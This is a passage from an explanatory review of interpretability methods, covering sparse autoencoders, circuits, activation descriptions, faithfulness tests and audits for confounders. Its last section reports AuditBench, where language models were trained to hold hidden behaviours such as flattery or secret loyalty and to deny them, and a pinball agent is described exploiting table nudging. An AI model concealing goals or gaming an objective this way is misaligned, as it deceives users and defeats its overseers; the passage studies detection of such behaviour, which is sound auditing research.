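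Researchers call this splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns that an inactive feature is not evidence of missing information. The results also depend heavily on the sparsity setting, K. In one reported experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, an autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. Nobody knows the correct list of features for a real language model, so researchers can't check K this way there.

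### Interventions and circuits

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change the activations, run the rest of the network, and see how the output changes. They may delete a feature, swap it for another or amplify it. In the X-ray network, the patient with both a shadow and a tag has activations (2, 1). The score stays at 3 when these are replaced with the activations of a patient with only the tag, (1, 2), but falls to 1 with those of a patient with only the shadow, (1, 0). The second swap changes the diagnosis to "healthy", so the decision for this patient depends on the tag.

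The measured effect of a concept depends on how the analyst changes the activations. Suppose the analyst deletes the shadow by moving the activations along the probe's direction, (2, −1), until the probe reads 0. The activations become (0.8, 1.6) and the score falls by 0.6 to 2.4. It would be wrong to attribute this drop to the shadow, because the new activations correspond to a film whose tag is a fifth fainter, and the fainter tag accounts for the whole drop. No patient produces those activations.

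Autoencoders bring a further complication, because their reconstructions are never perfect. If an analyst edits a feature and puts the reconstruction back into the model, the output may change because of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the decoded change to the original activation:

h′ = h + D × (z′ − z)

where D is the decoder matrix and z and z′ are the features before and after the edit. Even then, an edit can mislead in both directions. In a counterexample that they cite, an intervention changed the answer by waking up a route through the network that was dormant in normal use. Deleting a feature that the model does use may also change nothing, if another route can do the same job.

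Amplifying a feature gives the most visible results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and produced a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its answers. Replacing one feature with another reveals more about how a model reaches an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

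A circuit is a chain of features, such as the one from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Researchers use attribution to graph which features contribute to which, then intervene on the features to test the graph, which is only a hypothesis on its own. A claim about a circuit needs more evidence than a claim that one feature matters, because every link needs its own test. The features in the Dallas graph belong to a substitute network, which the researchers trained to imitate Claude with more readable parts. Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiment is still good evidence, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. Their main complaint is that each prompt took a great deal of human work.

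### Known and unknown concepts

Supervised methods need labels for a concept, so they find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A probe for lung shadows, however accurate, will never reveal the tag on the films unless someone first suspects that the tag matters and looks for it. An unsupervised method such as a sparse autoencoder could produce a feature for the tag without labels, but a person or a language model would still have to look at the films and notice the tag.

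Peng and colleagues use this difference to explain some disappointing results. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and compared them with probes on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether someone choosing the most promising method for each task would do better with the autoencoder probes as an option. With plenty of data, this person would choose them for 14 tasks and do slightly worse overall. The autoencoder probes gave no consistent gain with few examples or unbalanced classes, and plain logistic regression on the activations did better with mislabelled examples and under distribution shift.

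The gap also appears in artificial data with known features, which suggests that the way people label concepts in real text is not the only cause. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), simple probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 (a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports 0.998 against 0.897 on photographs, though the linear classifier there had more help from labels. Better autoencoders have not closed the gap so far. The new type in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks.

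*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning also often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. On another benchmark, which measures control over the language of a model's answers, a difference of average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. After the early negative results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

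Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tests someone had specified the concept in advance. An autoencoder can't add information to an activation, so it is no surprise that a probe trained with labels does at least as well on the original. They favour using autoencoders for open questions, such as which concepts predict whether readers will click on a headline. To use probes for this, researchers would first need a list of candidate concepts, and an autoencoder supplies thousands. These can include familiar concepts, such as surprise, that a researcher might not have guessed would predict clicks.

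This is a good argument for using autoencoders in discovery, but it mostly shows that they should be compared with methods other than probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried autoencoder features for finding spurious correlations and faulty labels, which are also unknown in advance, and simpler methods found the same problems. Concept directions can be used for discovery too, and researchers have used them to extract new chess concepts from a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues seem right to advise starting with a well-tuned probe if the concept is known, and putting the extra work into an autoencoder when a reusable list of features would help with many questions.

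### Descriptions in ordinary language

Since at least 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words. This would spare people the work of naming features, but a fluent description may contain no information from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that two early methods did no better than a language model without access to the activations. A fair test therefore needs to ask for information that is missing from the model's input text.

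Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompt to this model, called an activation oracle, contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the software adds the recorded activations at the placeholders. The training data had about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions and exercises in predicting neighbouring words. The researchers then tested the oracle on models that give hints about a secret word without stating it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. It matched or beat every earlier method on three of four tasks.

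At 21%, most answers are still wrong, and the oracle's output does not show which. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, found that asking the oracle for a confidence figure gave no useful signal. Sampling twenty answers and measuring how far they agreed worked better, as did having the oracle score a list of candidate words if the auditor could supply one. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends the oracles to image-generation models.

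Oracles are supervised, so their training covers only questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing the autoencoder's list of features with English text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation closely matches the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

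The descriptions contain many false details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Claims about general themes were right more often, as were claims that recurred from one token to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis, because a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

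Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. In the X-ray network, the words "red", "green", "blue" and "yellow" would be enough to reconstruct all four patients. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, which partly answers the objection, since most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But "a shadow and a tag" would also reconstruct the fourth patient perfectly, without showing which of the two the network uses.

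Researchers can also intervene by editing a description of the model's activations. When Claude appeared to be planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another experiment, a prompt offered the model a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't mention numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice, but they doubt that this makes it a belief about rewards, since a simple bias towards even numbers would respond to the edit in the same way.

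Descriptions of a model's activations can also reveal information that the model holds but barely uses. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on hidden attributes such as the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

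## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Researchers can't check an explanation of a large model by working through every possible input, as with the X-ray network, so they test its faithfulness indirectly. They remove the parts of an input that the explanation ranks highest to see whether the output changes, scramble the model to see whether the explanation changes, or plant a pattern to see whether the method finds it.

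### Removing the important parts

In a removal test, an analyst ranks the parts of an input by their attributed importance, deletes them one at a time from the top, and records the model's output after each deletion. The analyst then repeats this with a random order or another method's ranking. A faithful ranking should make the output fall faster. For the X-ray patient with a shadow and a tag, deleting the tag first takes the score from 3 to 1, while deleting the shadow first leaves it at 3. Relevance propagation and Shapley values both rank the tag first, so they do equally well here even though they give the shadow different shares, because the test checks only the order of the shares.

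Deletion can also create unnatural inputs. If a black square covers part of a photograph, the output may fall because the picture is strange, not because the model has lost information it was using. The same problem arises when researchers delete activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons (single units of the network) to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The same pattern appeared with rephrased questions and with ten new ones. These results alone do not show that the 12 neurons held knowledge about capitals.

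But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they took on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. A typical value was about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so zero was about twenty times further away than the values from other questions. The neurons seem to work like a constant term in a formula, which the model needs but which carries no information about Paris or Stockholm. Swapping in values from another real input is a better control than deletion, though it is harder with photographs, where a patch from another picture can look as odd as a black square.

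Removal can also understate what matters, because another part of the input may do the same job.

### Scrambling the model

In the late 2010s, researchers often judged heatmaps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a stricter check. They made a heatmap with a trained image network, then replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. After each step they made a new heatmap and measured its similarity to the original. If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change a great deal once the learned weights are gone. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

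Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it sends the gradient back through the network, and its heatmaps barely changed however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative shares lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but people could still make out the bird in the picture. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies by the input. Every pixel on a black background is 0 and gets a share of 0 whatever the weights are, so the outline of the object survives.

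A heatmap that stays the same when the weights change can't help anyone debug the model, at least on that kind of image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of this test depends on the data. It used images with more than one object, built so that the researchers knew which object decided the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different results for a random network, so this time it passed. With a photograph of a single bird, a faithful heatmap and an edge detector may both outline the bird. Passing is weak evidence too, because a method that used the weights only to scatter dots at random would change completely when the weights did.

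Newer methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper proposes testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

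Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then predicted from the description alone where in a text each feature was active. The AUROC of these predictions was about the same for trained and random weights in the largest model, but higher for trained weights in the smallest.

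A control experiment suggests that random networks score so well because their weights still turn the same word into similar activations, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred, so that no word had the same input twice, the scores fell nearly to chance. Features from random networks also tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

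A high average score therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found learned patterns. Heap and colleagues say they do not deny that autoencoders find more structure in trained models than in random ones, but their experiment did not settle how much more. They also cite earlier work on chess in which the difference was considerable.

### Planting a known pattern

To check whether an explanation is true, researchers have to set the correct answer beforehand. They build a known pattern into the data or the model, run the explanation method without giving it the answer, and measure how much of the pattern it recovers. Pahde and colleagues, for example, inserted timestamps into photographs of skin.

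In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody could do for a real model. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common. This is a problem for validation, because an inspector is often looking for a fault that shows up rarely.

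The weakness of planted patterns is that they may differ from real ones. Here the features were independent of each other, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. The artificial activations were also built as sums of fixed directions, a description that may be only roughly true of activations in language models.

A second experiment therefore used real activations from trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, this time with parts of the *autoencoder* made random. On the standard measures, these autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

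These numbers are less damning than they look, because in the version that did best on descriptions and editing, the feature directions could still move during training. Each only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A direction made of 0.8 parts random vector and 0.6 parts true feature, at right angles to each other, meets that limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. In a layer with 2,304 units, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to around 0.6. The usual measures are therefore sensitive to some learning, but they don't distinguish a well-learned set of features from a half-random one.

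### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, mentioned earlier, applies to any attribution method with two properties. The first, completeness, is that the shares the method assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference data. The second, linearity, is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

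Two invented loan models, each with income as its only input, illustrate the problem. Model A outputs the income itself. Model B outputs 3 × income − 4 × max(0, income − 0.5).

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (the applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Since income is the only feature, completeness gives it a share of 1 in both models. Yet a small rise in income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Anyone who sees only the share must give the same advice in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing a model for any combination of share and behaviour near the applicant. The construction uses only straight segments, which neural networks can easily reproduce. For any rule that guesses from the share whether the output rises or falls, the guaranteed success rates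 on rising and falling models add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss already achieves with 0.5 on each.

This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks of similar accuracy on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is less worrying because the experiment treated single pixels as features, whereas people look at whole regions of a heatmap.

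The theorem does not apply to linear models, where a feature's share does determine which way the output moves when the feature changes, or to plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Where the theorem does apply, the shares still divide the output correctly, but they don't show how it would change if the inputs changed.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that crediting groups instead of single features avoids it. A model that outputs 1 only when two features are both present shows why groups help. Crediting each feature with 0.5 suggests that removing one would halve the output, but the output would drop to 0.

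### Several circuits for one behaviour

We can test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. Even the X-ray network has more than one circuit that passes. All four decisions stay the same whether we cut only the link from the shadow to h2 or both of the shadow's links, so one valid circuit includes the shadow and another leaves it out.

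Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to test every circuit. One network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates. For example, "either one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are different procedures with identical results, and the activations were not enough to distinguish such interpretations. In a larger set of networks, none had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them down to one.

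Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same ambiguity in GPT-2, a real but old language model. GPT-2 had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the network, and both got every sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and they could remove any one of the three and still find another good circuit.

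Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are valid and that GPT-2 does the task in many partly redundant ways, but their results leave some doubt. When they switched off only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than chance, even though over 90% of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the second circuit would show what part of GPT-2 *can* do, but not necessarily what GPT-2 normally does.

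The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz produced the same change in three smaller models by overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question, then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Overwriting between four and eight neurons was enough, depending on the model. For 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer. The study is small, but it shows why the claim that a group of neurons can change an answer is much weaker than the claim that the group is the mechanism behind it.

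Whether this matters depends on what people want from the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying entities but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any circuit that does so reliably. An inspector needs to be more careful, because the model may also use information that a circuit leaves out, even if the circuit reproduces the behaviour. In the X-ray network, the smallest circuit omits the shadow, but the shadow still raises the score of an untagged patient.

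### Several models for one dataset

An explanation can also be perfectly faithful to a model and still give a poor account of the data. Suppose that in some hospital's records every patient with a shadow also has a tag, and nobody else has either. A linear model should output 3 for the sick patients and 0 for the rest:

score = a × shadow + b × tag

Any weights with a + b = 3 fit the data perfectly, so the data don't determine a or b individually.

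The random starting point determines how the total is divided between a and b. The two inputs are always equal, so each step of ordinary gradient training changes a and b by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If training starts from a = 0.4 and b = −0.2, it ends at 1.8 and 1.2. If it starts from −1 and 1, it ends at 0.5 and 2.5. A faithful explanation would rank the shadow first in the first model and the tag first in the second. Both rankings would be correct, but they would differ because of the starting points, not because of anything about patients. The difference matters when a patient has a shadow but no tag. With a threshold of 1.5, the first model outputs "sick" and the second "healthy".

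The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Real features are seldom identical, but the more closely they are correlated, the less the data constrain how much a model relies on each. Flexible models can also agree on all the data and differ on any other input. Anyone using a model for discovery should therefore retrain it several times and distrust any pattern that doesn't appear every time.

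An extreme case is the fast neural network that physicists train to reproduce the output of a slow simulation. Gambhir and colleagues explain that such a substitute can be useful even if its workings are opaque, as long as its predictions match the simulation's. A faithful account of those workings would describe the substitute, not necessarily the physics. Being able to read a formula is also no evidence that it is right. Gambhir and colleagues note that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for its constant.

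### Judging explanations by their use

Because it is hard to show that an explanation is true, some researchers prefer to ask what people can do with it. In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed judging interpretability research by whether it is "actionable", meaning that its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and how strong the evidence is that the action helps. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

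They particularly object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Their example is AxBench, a steering benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods. A developer who only wants to change a chatbot's behavior therefore has good reason to try a prompt first.

Steering results are weaker evidence of whether an explanation is true. A prompt can make a chatbot talk about bridges without revealing how it represents them, so an explanation may be true even if steering with it works less well than prompting. A successful edit doesn't show that an explanation is true either, since the half-random autoencoders edited facts just as well as the fully trained ones. Orgad and colleagues argue that demanding practical results helps weed out findings that are artefacts of one analysis. This seems right, but usefulness can't replace tests of faithfulness,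 and they keep faithfulness as a separate criterion.

The main objection to the proposal is that nobody can tell in advance which findings will be useful. David Bau made this case for curiosity-driven research in a 2025 essay. Orgad and colleagues do not disagree, and say they want the field to track practical results, not require them of every paper. Their own examples support Bau's argument. For example, a 2021 study described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory that stores keys and values, without proposing a use for the idea, and other researchers later built on it to edit facts inside models. Such examples show that exploratory work can lead to practical uses, but they don't show how often it does, because people pick them in hindsight.

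## Finding undesired behaviour

A single explanation may be unfaithful, or faithful but atypical, so people who check a model for undesired behaviour usually look at many. They compute explanations for a large set of inputs, group the similar ones, and ask someone who knows the subject whether each group reflects an acceptable reason. If a group looks wrong, they change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes too. In the X-ray network, every patient the model labels "sick" has the same heatmap, with 0 for the shadow and 3 for the tag, so there is only one group to judge. A radiologist would know that a tag doesn't justify a diagnosis. Erasing the tag from a film would change the output to "healthy", confirming that the model relies on it.

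### Grouping heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, which leaves the grouping to a computer. A program makes a heatmap of each image by relevance propagation, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and compares them in pairs. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of two heatmaps h(i) and h(j):

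s(i,j) = exp(−‖h(i) − h(j)‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how fast it falls. The program links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours in a graph, with the similarities as weights, and computes the graph Laplacian

L = I − D⁻¹S

Here S is the table of similarities, D holds each heatmap's total similarity to its neighbours, and I is the identity matrix. If we give every heatmap a number, multiplying by L replaces each number with its difference from the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers. The results are close to 0 if similar heatmaps have similar numbers, so the program finds the sets of numbers that L shrinks the most, which are the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.

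Suppose two heatmaps are centred on a horse and two on a tag in the corner. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs, ignoring each heatmap's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives every heatmap the same value. The eigenvector for 0.33 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the horse heatmaps from the tag heatmaps. The jump from 0.33 to 1.83, called an eigengap, suggests two groups. With thousands of heatmaps, the program keeps several eigenvectors, uses them as coordinates for the heatmaps, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on those coordinates.

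Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on the horse classifier that relied on copyright tags, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The heatmaps fell into four groups: a horse with its rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network with similarly high accuracy on the same contest data.

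The researchers had already seen the tag in single heatmaps, so a second finding is better evidence that grouping can reveal unsuspected faults. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. This padding was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They noticed it after finding large eigengaps for the aeroplane class, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

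Someone still has to decide whether a pattern is a fault. Another of their networks played a video pinball game better than people do, but its heatmaps assigned almost no relevance to the flippers. It scored by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the same switch. That is a sensible way to win the video game, but a real pinball table would soon register a tilt and end the turn.

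### The hospital instead of the disease

Hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, so medical images often contain confounders. Delzer and Bender describe a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

Delzer and Bender built a similar case from microscope images of healthy tissue and of tissue to which breast cancer had spread. The images came from two hospitals, one with pinker slides and the other with more purple ones. They selected 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from the first hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the second. A network trained on these images correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was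 only 55.3% overall and 9.2% for the worst combination.

The validation score was high because only four of the 200 validation images broke the pattern, so a model that used only the colour would have scored 98%. Real hospitals would rarely differ this much, and the experiment doesn't measure how common such faults are, but it shows that an ordinary test can miss one completely.

Delzer and Bender also tested whether spectral relevance analysis would reveal the confounder in nine versions of five datasets. They could not get usable groups for four versions. The method was consistently accurate only on artificial pictures of squares, where the confounder was the brightness of the background. In one set of faces, where the confounder was how bold a watermark was, only six of the 30 images in one group belonged there.

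Automatic clustering almost never worked for Delzer and Bender, so they mostly had to plot the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map and draw the groups by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had already proposed such maps for inspecting larger datasets. Delzer and Bender knew which confounder they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who did not could have found the same groups. Their test was hard because the rarest combinations had only about ten images each.

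In some of these failures, the method may have found a real confounder that nobody had planted. In the tissue data, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few slides, all of healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender counted this as a distraction from the planted confounder, but the bar could equally have been a confounder itself. They did not test whether the network used it.

An inspector with thousands of heatmaps can also rank them instead of grouping them. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) ranks images by how well the heatmap agrees with a region that a person has marked as relevant. One measure is the share of highlighted pixels inside that region. If a radiologist has outlined the lungs, a heatmap that highlights only a hospital tag scores 0, so an inspector who starts with the lowest scores can find the problem without suspecting tags beforehand. However,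 a low score can be harmless, as when a model uses the tracks to recognise a locomotive, and a model that wrongly relies on the colour of a tissue sample can still score high, because the colour lies inside any region a pathologist would mark. A dermatologist and a machine-learning researcher who tried the tool found it faster than their usual inspection, but two users are little evidence.

### Searching a model by meaning

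Heatmaps show where the evidence lies in an image. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents software that catalogues what a network's neurons respond to. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the part the neuron responds to. It passes the crops to a CLIP model, which turns images and text into vectors and places those with similar meanings close together. The average of the crops' vectors represents the neuron. An inspector can then type "watermark" and list the neurons whose vectors are closest to that word's vector.

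For an audit, the inspector writes one list of acceptable concepts and another of confounders. A neuron with the vector n gets a score for each list:

a = the largest value, over all concepts c in the list, of s(c, n) − s(empty, n)

where s is cosine similarity and "empty" is the vector of a text that names no concept. A positive score on the second list makes the neuron a suspect. If neither score is positive, a person has to look at the crops. The software also uses relevance propagation to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the predictions, because a neuron that responds to watermarks is harmless if the model ignores it.

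Dreyer and colleagues audited a network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They based their acceptable concepts on dermatologists' ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). The confounders, taken from earlier studies, included hair, plasters, rulers and reddish skin. Neurons for red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma". A neuron for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma", perhaps because doctors measure the spots that worry them. In the layer before the output, 40 of the 512 neurons responded to such artefacts.

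To confirm this, the researchers pasted rulers and plasters into clean photographs and gave others a red tint. The network was sensitive to all three changes, even after they switched off the 40 neurons. With those neurons off, the tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma photographs by over 20%. The audit had found a real weakness, but not every part of the network that contributed to it. The drop in accuracy is also odd, because if red skin counts towards "not melanoma", a red tint should make those photographs easier to classify. An artificial tint may affect the network differently from naturally red skin, in which case the test doesn't confirm quite the same pattern that the audit found.

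Dreyer and colleagues also measured how understandable neurons are, for example by how similar a neuron's crops are to each other. These measures correlated at more than 0.74 with the judgments of over 218 people recruited online. This is evidence that the measures can predict which neurons people will find easy to interpret, but not that they help people find more faults. In the skin-cancer audit, the faults were on the list from the start. Neurons that match neither list are a more promising place to look for new faults. In a general image classifier, such neurons led the researchers to discover that the model used palm trees as a cue for "ox".

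### Audits of language models

A language model's undesired behaviour may appear only in certain conversations, and asking the model about it may not help. Since 2025, researchers have used games to test audits. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, let an auditor look for it, and measure how much each tool improves the auditor's chances of finding it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from admitting it. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It questioned each model at length and then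 made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
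| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. In the first, the auditor drops the chat format and lets the model continue a piece of text. In the second, the model writes what the *user* might say next. In the third, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer. These techniques helped only after a helper model wrote many different prompts for them, so their success depended on the variety of prompts.

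Tools that use activations helped less. On models trained with documents and the weaker of the two kinds of secrecy training, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with conversations, they made almost no difference. Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, were among the best of the five and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

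These results look worse for activation oracles than those of Karvonen and colleagues, whose oracle matched or beat the best methods without access to the model's internals on two of three tasks. But in those tasks the oracle was given a specific question, such as which secret word a model had learned to hint at, while the auditor in AuditBench had to work out what was strange about the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes hardly used a tool, sometimes could not separate useful output from noise, and sometimes drew no conclusion from good evidence. A more capable auditor might therefore get more out of the same tools.

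Text completion's advantage may also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. It was right in over 80% of audits of document-trained models, but gave only modest gains on conversation-trained ones, and these largely disappeared after the stricter secrecy training. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will probably write similar ones when given a blank page. If the behaviour had arisen by accident, there would be no such documents for the model to imitate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the same general point, that nobody yet knows whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

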